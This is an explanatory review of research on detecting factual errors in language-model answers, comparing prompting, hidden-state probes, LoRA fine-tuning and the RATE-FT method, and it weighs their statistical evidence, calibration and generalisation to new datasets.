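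*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical width for a matrix and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. $B$ and $A$ have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.4% of the original number. Adapting two such matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would take about 4.2 million trainable weights, or 0.05% of the model. Qin and colleagues don't report their rank, so their count may differ.

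LoRA mainly saves memory during training. The usual optimisers store two running averages for every weight they adjust, which triples the memory needed for those weights. LoRA needs these averages only for $A$ and $B$. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu et al. report 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory.

Training usually starts with small random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

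### From a claim to a score

Qin and colleagues used the same true-or-false prompt for fine-tuning as for prompting and probing. For the false claim in the Amber Room answer, training works like this:

1. The prompt presents the claim that a reconstruction of the Amber Room opened in the Catherine Palace in 1993. The target reply is "False".
2. The model, with the adapter ($A$ and $B$) in place, computes probabilities for the first token of its reply.
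3. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target word. If "False" gets 0.3, the penalty is 1.20. At 0.6 it would be 0.51.
4. The optimiser adjusts $A$ and $B$ to reduce the penalty and leaves $W$ alone.

After fine-tuning on many claims, the model can be used as a detector. P(factual) is still the probability of "True" as the first output token, so checking a claim takes no more compute than it did with prompting before fine-tuning.

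Because $W$ hasn't changed, an operator can switch the adapter off for ordinary use and on to check claims. This requires only one copy of the large model and a small file of adapter weights. The operator could instead add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, which saves a little computation on each token, but the result would no longer be the original model.

### The existing methods side by side

The table gives balanced accuracy for all the methods that Qin and colleagues tried before developing their own. Only the last two learned from labelled training claims.

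| Method | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Sampling 20 more answers | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| True or false | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Reasoning, then true or false | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Probe on hidden states | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 76.1% | 78.2% |

Fine-tuning beats the true-or-false prompt by 6.2 points on LongFact and 5.9 on biographies. Both methods use the same prompt and output token, so the whole gain comes from training on labelled claims. The probe is trained on the same labels but leaves the model unchanged, and it gains 4.5 and 4.7 points over the prompt. Changing the hidden states therefore adds only 1.7 and 1.2 points.

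Even those points may not all come from the hidden states. The probe uses a separate small network to turn hidden states into a score, while the fine-tuned model uses its own output layer. The probe might also have done better if it had read hidden states from a well-chosen layer. Under the rough conversion used earlier, half the smallest gain from choosing the layer well in *Grounding Probes* would be enough for the probe to catch up with the fine-tuned model on LongFact.

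Fine-tuning beats reasoning by 3.4 points on biographies but by only 1.2 points on LongFact. It also gives verdicts faster, but unlike reasoning, it needs claims to train on.

### How much of the lead could be chance

For a LongFact test set of 271 claims, the smaller of the two possible sizes, the standard error of 2.6 points mentioned earlier comes from

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.761 \times 0.239}{271}} \approx 0.026.$$

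The range within two standard errors of 76.1% is about 71% to 81%. The 1.7-point lead over the probe amounts to about five claims.

If the probe and the fine-tuned model had been tested on separate sets of claims, the standard error of the difference between them would be 3.7 points. Testing both on the same claims allows a more precise comparison. Claims that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference, so the standard error depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on $m$ of $n$ claims, it is roughly $\sqrt{m}/n$.

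If the two methods disagree on 27 of the 271 claims, with the fine-tuned model right on 16 and the probe right on 11, the fine-tuned model leads by 1.8 points. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The best case for fine-tuning is that they disagree on only five claims and the fine-tuned model gets all five right. Even then, if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would get all five right about once in 16 tries.

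If the dataset's size is read the other way, the test set has 542 claims. The same rate of disagreement would then give a standard error of 1.4 points, and the lead would still be only slightly larger than this error. Qin and colleagues don't report how often the two methods disagreed or a significance test for this comparison.

Fine-tuning also beat probing on biographies and on LongFact with three other models, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. This makes it more likely that fine-tuning has a small but real advantage, though the five comparisons aren't fully independent. They also don't show how much the scores would vary if Qin and colleagues repeated the training with a different random start.

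The evidence that the fine-tuned detector beats the untrained true-or-false prompt is stronger. Its lead of 6.2 points is about 2.3 standard errors if the two methods disagree on a fifth of the 271 claims, and it has a similar lead on biographies.

### How many labelled examples it takes

Kapoor and colleagues had already argued for fine-tuning in 2024, using short answers to questions. Each of their training examples contained a question, the model's answer and a grade of correct or incorrect. They compared three designs:

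- a probe, which is a small network on the last layer of a frozen model
- LoRA, which keeps that network but also adapts the model underneath it
- LoRA with a prompt, which drops the extra network and has the model choose between "i" for no and "ii" for yes.

Kapoor and colleagues trained six models on about 20,000 examples from 16 datasets and tested them on MMLU. The probe was enough to beat the untrained baselines when the answer options were shown, but good results required both the LoRA adapter and the prompt when the models wrote their own answers. Qin and colleagues' detector is closest to this combination of LoRA and a prompt.

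They also tried smaller training sets, down to 200 examples. Training on about 1,000 examples was enough to beat the simpler baselines and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Performance kept improving with more data, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples.

By that standard, Qin and colleagues had enough data to benefit but might have gained from more. Their training set had about 1,900 or 3,800 claims, depending on what the figure of 2,711 means. The comparison is approximate because Kapoor and colleagues graded answers against known correct ones, while labels based on search results are probably noisier. Noisy labels carry less information, so a detector would need more of them.

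Some of Obeso and colleagues' probes needed no more than 2,000 answers per model, but that number isn't directly comparable because each long answer contains many labeled entities.

### Keeping the scores honest

A detector can rank claims well and still give misleading probabilities. Its scores are *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the claims that get 0.8 are true. *Expected calibration error* is calculated by grouping claims by score and averaging the gaps between each group's average score and the share of its claims that are true, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 claims get a score of 0.9 but only 70% of them are true, and 40 claims get 0.6, of which 60% are true. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, or 12%.

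In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning gave an average calibration error of 29.9% across the six models. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions reduced the error to 10.8%. The AUC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716, so the penalty improved calibration much more than ranking.

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the *KL divergence* between its new distribution $q$ and its original distribution $p$:

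$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives "1993" a probability of 0.5, "2003" 0.3 and "1979" 0.2, and the adapter changes these to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The KL divergence is then about 0.026.

Kapoor and colleagues label their penalty "KL" in the results, but their appendix specifies a relative of it, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = (p+q)/2$:

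$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

They had tried the KL divergence in both directions, and neither direction worked as well. Anyone reproducing the result should use the version in the appendix.

Qin and colleagues don't report calibration error, and balanced accuracy at a tuned threshold can't reveal it.

### Adapting the hidden states under a probe

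Obeso and colleagues inserted LoRA adapters into all the layers below the linear probe from the previous section, then trained the adapters and the probe together on the same token labels. The table gives results on LongFact, with recall at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Model | AUC with LoRA | Gain over linear probe | Recall with LoRA | Gain over linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.04 | 68% | 9 points |
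| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.90 | 0.04 | 72% | 8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 0.05 | 62% | 8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 66% | 12 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.89 | 0.04 | 68% | 10 points |

This test is better evidence that changing the hidden states helps than Qin and colleagues' comparison, because it uses a linear probe as the final classifier in both cases. It also covers 1,000 long answers, each with many entities. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain in AUC is equivalent to about 4 points of balanced accuracy by the rough conversion, compared with 1.7 for Qin and colleagues.

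The gain has a cost if the detector has to flag errors while the model writes. The adapter must then be on during writing, so it changes the answer as well as the detector's score. Obeso and colleagues controlled this with a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is either the KL divergence from the original model or the standard next-token prediction loss. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to preserving the model's behaviour.

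They checked that behaviour in three ways. They measured the average KL divergence per token, tested the model on MMLU, and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the judge had no overall preference. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
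| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a KL penalty, the adapter lowers the model's MMLU score by 7.5 points and makes its answers clearly worse. A KL weight of 0.5 prevents this and keeps about 90% of the gain in AUC.

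The headline AUCs of 0.89 and 0.90 come from the default setting, a next-token penalty with a weight of 0.01. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained this way wins only 34.4% of comparisons with the original, so it would be a poor choice for also writing the answers. The version with a KL weight of 0.5 suits real-time detection much better.

Qin and colleagues avoid this trade-off because their adapter can stay off until the answer is finished. However, the warnings then arrive later, as they do with the group's probe.

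### A case where fine-tuning barely helped

Obeso and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give a verdict in words. They used the earlier yes-or-no question about whole sentences, with LoRA adapters and 10,000 balanced examples for long answers. This improved only marginally on prompting without fine-tuning, which had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.68.

That is hard to reconcile with the 6.2 points that Qin and colleagues gained on prompts from the same dataset. A general failure of LoRA can't explain it, because LoRA did well in Obeso and colleagues' own probes.

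Obeso and colleagues' task may have been harder to learn, because a sentence in a conversation may contain several facts, whereas Qin and colleagues' detector judges one self-contained claim. The probes train on labels for individual tokens, which show much more precisely where the errors are. Obeso and colleagues also chose their prompt before fine-tuning, and acknowledge that choosing the prompt and fine-tuning the model jointly, or adding written reasoning to the training data, might have worked better.

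The self-judged labels discussed earlier could also explain some of the gap. Fine-tuning can teach Qin and colleagues' model to repeat its own tendencies as a judge, such as accepting vague claims about famous people, which will raise its test score. In Obeso and colleagues' experiment, a Llama model would have to learn Claude's tendencies from scratch. Testing on human labels would show how much of the 6.2 points remains.

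### What the model learns

A fine-tuned detector might flag the 1993 date for three different reasons. The model may already have information that points to 2003, and training may have taught it to use that information in its verdict. It may have learned that claims about reopening dates are often wrong, whatever the date. Or it may have first learned the correct year from a training claim.

Kapoor and colleagues tested how well a detector can predict errors by learning which questions the model tends to get wrong. They replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect answer options but kept the original grades. A question the model had answered correctly now appeared with a wrong answer and the grade "correct". The detector could therefore learn to predict the grades only from the questions.

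Surprisingly, models trained this way did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, though much worse than models fine-tuned on those answers. Recognising risky topics can therefore explain a good part of a detector's success, at least on exam questions, but fine-tuning must also teach the detector something about how the answer relates to the question.

Another experiment replaced the model's hidden states with *sentence embeddings*, vectors from a separate model that represent a text's meaning. A classifier trained on these embeddings did about as well as a probe on the hidden states. The embeddings contain nothing about the answering model's internal uncertainty, so a probe could reach the same score without using that uncertainty. Fine-tuning again did much better than both. The experiment doesn't show why, since the fine-tuned model might be drawing on stored facts or just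 getting better at recognising risky topics.

Neither experiment separates knowledge the model already had from facts it learned during fine-tuning. The small number of examples suggests that the model doesn't rely mainly on new facts, because 1,000 graded answers can't contain much of the knowledge needed for 57 subjects. This argument is weaker for Qin and colleagues' detector, because claims from the same answer may appear in both its training and test sets. A detector trained on LongFact also keeps only about 40% of its gain over the prompt when it judges biographies.

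If fine-tuning does bring out knowledge the model already has, much of it may be knowledge of the subject rather than of the model's own mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral-7B was better than LLaMA-2-7B at predicting whether LLaMA-2-7B's answers were correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in larger models on MMLU, where a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B was better than a fine-tuned Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct.

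In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Overall, probes trained on the model's own hidden states did no better than probes trained on another model's. But different models tend to get the same questions right, which can hide an advantage from using the model's own states. If two models differ in correctness on only 10% of questions, a 20-point advantage on those questions raises the probe's overall accuracy by 2 points.

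When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the models disagreed, the model's own hidden states worked consistently better for factual questions, but not for mathematics. The advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers onward, which would be consistent with the model recalling facts from training. A detector built on the same model may therefore have some information that another model lacks, but the study tested probes on questions, not fine-tuned detectors judging claims.

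A better test for long answers would compare true and false claims from the same answer, after removing every claim in that answer from the training data. Both kinds of claim would then have nearly the same topic, and the detector couldn't have learned the facts from neighbouring claims. If fine-tuning still beat the prompt by about 6 points, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning brings out knowledge the model already has.

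## Adding rationales and a question-answering task

In plain fine-tuning, the model learns only to label each claim "True" or "False". The labelling procedure also produces a written reason for each verdict, drawn from the search results, but plain fine-tuning doesn't use it. Qin and colleagues use these reasons in RATE-FT (Rationale and Auxiliary Task Enhanced Fine-Tuning), which also turns each claim into a question and trains the detector to answer it.

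### Two training examples from one claim

For the false claim in the Amber Room answer, the procedure works like this:

1. The labelling step supplies the label "False" and the model's reason for it, for example that the search results date the opening to 2003. This reason is the *rationale*.
2. The label and the rationale together become the target reply of a detection example, with the claim as input.
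3. The model reads the claim and the rationale, picks out the key information (here, the date) and turns it into a question with a short correct answer.
4. The model adds an explanation of the answer, which the prompt tells it to keep different from the rationale.
5. The question becomes the input of a second training example, and the answer and explanation become its target reply.

The table shows what each method would train on. The wording is invented.

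| Training example | Input | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | The claim that a reconstruction of the Amber Room opened in the Catherine Palace in 1993 | False |
| RATE-FT, detection | The same claim | False. Several search results date the opening to 2003. |
| RATE-FT, question answering | When did the reconstruction of the Amber Room open in the Catherine Palace? | 2003. It opened for the 300th anniversary of St Petersburg. |

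A true claim supplies both a question and its answer. For example, "Andreas Schlüter designed the Amber Room" gives the question "Who designed the Amber Room?" and the answer "Andreas Schlüter". If the claim is false, the correct answer has to come from the rationale, which in turn relies on the search.

Writing the questions takes extra calls to the model but no further searches. Both kinds of example go into one training set, which is about twice as large as the set for plain fine-tuning.

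A labelling mistake can do more damage in RATE-FT than in plain fine-tuning. If the labels included SAFE's mistake about *City of God*, for example, RATE-FT would train the detector to reply "True" to the claim that the film had 50 Academy Award nominations, to justify that claim in a rationale and to answer "50" when asked how many nominations the film had.

### Why the label comes before the rationale

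RATE-FT prompts the model to answer "True" or "False" before explaining, so the detector can take P(factual) from the first output token and stop there. This avoids the extra computation of chain-of-thought prompting, and checking a claim takes the same amount of computation as with plain fine-tuning.

For a claim $c$ with label $\ell$ and a rationale of $n$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the training penalty is

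$$-\log p(\ell \mid c) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid c, \ell, r_{<i}).$$

Plain fine-tuning uses only the first term of the penalty. The model writes the rationale after the label, so the rationale can't directly affect the label's probability, whereas it would if it came first. Training on the rationale instead affects the label through the adapter, whose weights are used to produce both. A weight change that makes the model more likely to write "2003" in the rationale may also make it more likely to reply "False" to the claim.

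The label is a small part of this sum. If "False" has a probability of 0.6 and the rationale has 50 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7, the label contributes 0.51 to the penalty and the rationale contributes 17.8, so the label accounts for less than 3% of the total. Qin and colleagues don't say whether they gave the label extra weight. If they didn't, most of the training went into producing rationales, which the finished detector doesn't do.

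### Results

The table compares the balanced accuracy of plain fine-tuning and RATE-FT. Each row covers one model, with a separate detector trained on claims from that model's answers.

| Model and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | RATE-FT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 76.1% | 79.6% | 3.5 points |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 78.2% | 80.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LongFact | 80.6% | 83.8% | 3.2 |
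| Mistral-7B, LongFact | 70.8% | 73.4% | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LongFact | 78.4% | 81.1% | 2.7 |

RATE-FT also beats reasoning before the verdict by 4.7 points on LongFact and 6.1 on biographies, although its detector writes only one word.

The gains over plain fine-tuning are larger and more consistent than fine-tuning's lead over the probe. In their preprint, Qin and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for the comparison on Llama-3-8B but don't name the test. By the formula in the previous section, the difference on LongFact can be that significant only if the two detectors disagree on at most about 5% of the claims if the test set has 271, or about 10%, which is easier to believe, if it has 542.

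Qin and colleagues also divided the LongFact results by the length of the original answer, measured in tokens.

| Length of answer | Plain fine-tuning | RATE-FT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 74.4% | 77.6% | 3.2 points |
| 500 to 1,000 tokens | 77.2% | 80.9% | 3.7 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | 75.1% | 78.0% | 2.9 |

Neither detector appears to get steadily worse as answers get longer, which is unsurprising because both judge each claim without the rest of the answer. The higher scores in the middle row may be due to chance. The overall scores suggest that a little over half of the test claims come from answers of middle length, which leaves perhaps 60 to 120 claims in each of the other groups. Scores for groups of that size have a standard error of about 4 to 5 points.

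### What the ablations and controls rule out

An *ablation* removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Qin and colleagues removed the question-answering task and the rationales in turn.

| Training data | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only (plain fine-tuning) | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Labels and rationales | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| Labels and question answering | 77.9% | 79.5% |
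| All three (RATE-FT) | 79.6% | 80.9% |

On LongFact, rationales alone add 1.4 points and questions alone add 1.8. Together they add 3.5, which is close to the sum, and the pattern on biographies is similar. If the detector had learned the same thing from both, adding the second would probably have helped less than adding the first. But each separate gain amounts to fewer than ten test claims, too few to establish that the effects are additive.

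The version without rationales may still use them indirectly. Qin and colleagues describe using the rationale to find the correct answer for a false claim, and they don't describe another way of building the questions for this ablation. If they used the same method here, the training data would still contain "2003". They also don't say whether they kept the explanations after the answers.

RATE-FT might also win just because it has twice as many training examples. Qin and colleagues ran two controls on LongFact to test this:

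- They had GPT-4 paraphrase the claims and added the paraphrases to the plain fine-tuning data, which made it about as large as RATE-FT's. Balanced accuracy was 76.8%, only 0.7 points above plain fine-tuning. More examples, or more wordings of the same claim, therefore don't explain most of the gain.
- They cut RATE-FT's training data in half, to about the size of the plain fine-tuning set. Balanced accuracy was 78.5%, still 2.4 points above plain fine-tuning. RATE-FT therefore doesn't need a larger number of examples to win.

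The second result is more impressive. Half of RATE-FT's examples are questions, so the reduced set contains only about half as many "True" and "False" labels as plain fine-tuning uses. Getting more from each labelled claim is an advantage when those claims are expensive.

Both controls match the number of RATE-FT examples but not their content. A paraphrase of the 1993 claim still has the one-word reply "False", while the RATE-FT examples contain whole sentences, with facts that appear nowhere in the plain fine-tuning data. Qin and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the auxiliary task rather than from extra data. The controls support this if "extra data" means more examples like the plain fine-tuning ones, but they don't show which property of the new examples helps.

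### A second view of the same fact

Qin and colleagues explain the gain by analogy with human learning. Medical students learn the same anatomy from diagrams, simulations and dissections. Similarly, a model that judges the Amber Room claim and also answers a question about the date would learn the same material in two ways, which would help it generalise.

The paraphrase control gives this idea some support, since changing the task helps more than changing the words. But an analogy with students isn't evidence about how LoRA changes a language model, and the idea needs a test on claims unrelated to the training facts. Qin and colleagues also say that the question-answering task should make the model's own answers more factual. That could mean the model gets better at recalling facts it already had, or that it learns new ones.

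### Facts taught by the training data

The alternative explanation is that RATE-FT teaches the detector facts from the search results, which can help it judge any test claims about the same subjects.

Suppose the training set contains the 1993 claim, and the test set contains a true claim from the same answer, that the reconstruction opened for the 300th anniversary of St Petersburg. A detector trained only on labels has learned that one claim about the opening was false, which doesn't help it classify the second claim and could even make it more likely to label that claim false. With RATE-FT, the training data may also include an explanation that mentions the anniversary, which the detector can use to classify the claim as true.

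A gain of 3.5 points is one extra correct verdict for every 29 test claims. If about four in five test claims share an answer with a training claim, as estimated earlier, taught facts would need to correct the verdict, on balance, for only about one in 23 of those claims to produce this gain.

The half-data control is consistent with this explanation. If it dropped half of the claims at random, the share of test claims with a related training claim would fall from about 81% to 56% under the same assumptions, so many of the facts taught in training would still be useful. The fall in RATE-FT's gain from 3.5 to 2.4 points also fits, but less training data would probably reduce the gain under any explanation.

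Each model trains on corrections to its own hallucinations, so even a larger model, which knows more to begin with, can learn facts it got wrong. The similar gain on the 70-billion-parameter model is therefore not evidence against the idea that the gain comes from facts learned in training.

On the other hand, the training set is small compared with the range of LongFact's topics, and most claims from the same answer concern different details. Knowing when the reconstruction opened, for example, doesn't help a model judge who designed the original room. Facts taught in training can explain the whole gain only if related claims share details fairly often, and Qin and colleagues don't report how often they do.

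The detector may also be learning to imitate the judge, as it may in plain fine-tuning. Rationales could strengthen this effect because they show more than labels do about how the judge weighs evidence, including its recurring mistakes.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Splitting the data by topic would help show whether RATE-FT's lead comes from a second view or from taught facts. All claims about the Amber Room, for example, would go into either the training set or the test set, regardless of which answers they came from. Researchers would then train one model with plain fine-tuning and another with RATE-FT on the same claims, and compare them on the new topics. Taught facts would probably explain the lead if it vanished on those topics, but could hardly explain it if RATE-FT still led by about 3 points.

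A second experiment could replace RATE-FT's questions with equally long ones about unrelated subjects, to test whether the questions need to be about the same facts as the claims. The table shows what results each of three explanations predicts. The third is that practice in answering and explaining helps regardless of the subject.

| Experiment | Second view of the same fact | Taught facts | General practice |
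|---|---|---|---|
| Test on new topics only | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains |
| Train on unrelated questions | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks | Gain remains |

Researchers could also check this without new training. They could split the existing test claims by whether the fact that decides each claim appears in a training rationale or answer. If RATE-FT leads because its training taught the model these facts, its lead should be concentrated in the claims whose deciding fact appears there.

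The claim that the auxiliary task improves generalisation has not been tested directly on new data. Qin and colleagues trained detectors on LongFact and tested them on biographies, but both the preprint and the published paper report results only for prompting, sampling, the probe and plain fine-tuning, not for RATE-FT. RATE-FT's 80.9% on biographies comes from a different comparison, in which the detectors had evidently trained on biographies too. Plain fine-tuning scores 78.2% in that comparison, 3.5 points more than when it is trained only on LongFact. The results on three other models don't test generalisation to new data either, because Qin and colleagues retrained the detector for each model on LongFact claims.

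### When a second task doesn't improve detection

If training on any closely related task improves a detector, training it to write good answers should help too. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained on both tasks at the same time, aiming for a single model that writes better answers from documents in the prompt and flags its own errors. They attached a small classifier to a middle layer of the model to score each token as hallucinated or supported. They then trained LoRA adapters with two equally weighted losses, one for the classifier's mistakes and one for predicting the next token of the answer.

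With their data, any gain in detection is unlikely to come from facts the model was taught. The questions concern events after 23 May 2024, which the models they used to build the dataset couldn't have learned about in training. Half of the prompts leave out the passage with the answer, and the model should decline to answer those.

Training Llama-2-7B on both tasks raised the AUC for separating hallucinated tokens from the rest, using the middle layer's hidden states, from 0.789 to 0.896. The share of responses with a hallucination fell from 57.0% to 13.3%, partly because the model refused 45% of the prompts instead of 23%. But the hallucination rate also fell on prompts that contained the answer, from 43.0% to 15.5%. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, had less room to improve, and its hallucination rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

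Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on correct answers alone reduced its hallucination rate only to 43.8%, so detection training seems to have helped the writing. Fine-tuning on correct answers also didn't make hallucinated tokens easier to separate from the rest. When Ridder and colleagues dropped the writing task and trained Qwen3-4B only to detect hallucinations, its AUC rose slightly, from 0.927 to 0.931.

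RATE-FT's auxiliary task had the opposite effect, possibly because of what the extra text contains. In *RAGognizer*, the evidence is already in the prompt, so learning to write the answer gives the detector no new information about what is true. In RATE-FT, the answers state the facts that decide the labels. The contrast is easier to explain if an auxiliary task helps by teaching facts than if any second task helps, though checking an answer against a document is a different problem from checking it against memory.

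### Training for better answers

Before RATE-FT, Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, had already trained a model on facts and answers together. Their method, F2, aims to make answers more truthful and doesn't produce a detector. It combines three tasks, which for the Amber Room would be:

- given the question, write the answer "2003"
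- given the question, write a relevant fact, such as that the reconstruction opened for St Petersburg's 300th anniversary
- given the question and the fact, write the answer.

For a question $q$, fact $k$ and answer $a$, the penalties for the last two tasks add up to the penalty for writing the fact and the answer in sequence:

$$-\log p(k \mid q) - \log p(a \mid q, k) = -\log p(k, a \mid q).$$

F2 also gives extra weight to names and other important tokens in the fact. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 questions based on Wikipedia and tested it on FACTOR, where a model has to give the true continuation of a text a higher probability than several false ones. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.9% on news texts and from 58.7% to 61.1% on Wikipedia texts. The two gains were about the same, but the gain on Wikipedia texts should have been larger if F2 had mostly taught the model facts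 from Wikipedia.

That is modest evidence that training on facts can help beyond those facts. It doesn't show that the extra tasks were responsible, because the FACTOR results don't include a model trained only to answer questions. Hu and colleagues make that comparison on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model also used a method that edits hidden states. The model ranked the best answer first on 51.3% of questions without the two fact tasks and 51.8% with them, a difference of about four questions. Without the editing method, F2 scored 24.5% and the original model 24.6%.

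*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check itself before it answers a short factual question. The method, VeriFY, uses *verification traces*, which are written records of a check. In a trace for the Amber Room date, the model first answers "1993". A stronger model then writes a related question, such as which anniversary the opening marked. The model being trained answers this separately, then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, the trace ends with the model declining to answer.

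Training on the whole trace would also teach the model to write "1993". VeriFY therefore leaves wrong answers in the text but excludes them from the training penalty, so the model learns to react to a wrong answer without learning to produce it. This matters less for RATE-FT, because the false claim is in the input and the target reply corrects it.

Before training, Gemma-2-9B answered 77.0% of test questions correctly and 22.0% wrongly. After training with wrong answers excluded, it answered 74.3% correctly and 9.7% wrongly, and declined the rest. Training on the complete traces reduced wrong answers further, to 6.6%, but also reduced correct ones to 70.5%. The improvement carried over to three other question sets. On HotpotQA, for example, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 44.2% to 56.0%.

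The model itself writes the answers in VeriFY's traces, and when its first answer is wrong, the trace ends in a refusal instead of a correction from search. The method therefore teaches few new facts, although the stronger model's questions may contain some. VeriFY's success on other question sets makes it more plausible that RATE-FT's rationales teach a transferable way of judging claims. But VeriFY's model writes out its check before the final answer, whereas RATE-FT's model has to give its verdict first.

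Altinisik and colleagues also found that the results depend on which model writes the traces. Gemma-2-9B declined to answer about 16% of questions after training on its own traces, but only 1.5% after training on traces from a Qwen model. In RATE-FT, each model writes its own rationales. Reusing them for another model would save effort, but it would be worth testing whether they still help.

### Teaching facts on purpose

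If RATE-FT does teach facts, that is a problem for the paper's explanation but not necessarily for users. A detector for a narrow subject might benefit from learning as many facts about it as possible. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on Arabic questions in which one team took this approach. The rules banned search at run time but allowed outside data in training. The team used a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to find difficult facts and build training examples from them. It came second of six teams on Islamic knowledge, with a combined score of 82.6% for judging answers and choosing the right one from six options, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. The teams used different models, so the ranking doesn't show how much the taught facts contributed.

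The winning team made question answering part of the detector. It trained a model to choose the true option and, separately, the option that matches the answer under test. For the Amber Room, the first choice should be 2003 and the second 1993, and the mismatch indicates a hallucination. This method scored 85.9% in the same setting.

The same team did much worse in another part of the competition, on questions chosen because models often get them wrong. Its detection AUC was 0.66, while three Arabic text classifiers trained on labels and combined by averaging reached 0.77. The tests differ in other ways too, but the result suggests a limit to detecting errors by answering the question, since a detector that can't answer the question correctly has nothing reliable to compare the claim with.

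## Checking the detector on new topics, formats and models

In most of the tests so far, the training and test claims came from similar prompts, the same answering model and the same labelling procedure. In real use, a detector will have to handle subjects, kinds of answer and models that its training data didn't cover. It will do worse on them if it has learned patterns specific to one dataset instead of general signs of error.

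### From one dataset to another

Qin and colleagues trained detectors on LongFact and tested them on claims from biographies. The table compares the balanced accuracy of these detectors with that of detectors trained on biographies. The true-or-false prompt needs no training, so its score is the same in both columns.

| Method | Trained on biographies | Trained on LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 77.0% | 71.1% |
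| Fine-tuning | 78.2% | 74.7% |
| True or false, untrained | 72.3% | 72.3% |

The probe lost 5.9 points, which put it below the untrained prompt. Fine-tuning lost 3.5 points and stayed 2.4 points above the prompt. Qin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalises, but a 2.4-point lead could easily be chance on a test set the size of LongFact's. They didn't include RATE-FT in this test.

Some of the loss may come from the threshold. The untrained prompt has the same score in both tests, so its threshold was presumably tuned on biographies. If the trained detectors kept a threshold tuned on LongFact, they may still rank biography claims well but have the wrong threshold for them. Retuning it on a few labelled biographies would then recover part of the loss. Reporting AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would have shown whether this was the case.

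Obeso and colleagues found no loss in performance on HealthBench, a set of medical questions that they kept out of training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.856 on HealthBench and 0.854 on LongFact, and the version with LoRA had 0.896 and 0.894. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were equally close. Perplexity did much worse on HealthBench than on LongFact, so the medical questions weren't simply easier.

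The breadth of the training data probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Obeso and colleagues trained these probes on about 25,000 answers to prompts about law, medicine, science, history and biography, so HealthBench's prompts were of a new kind but covered a subject the probes had been trained on. Qin and colleagues had at most a few thousand claims, and an MLP probe with about a million weights can memorise much of a set that small.

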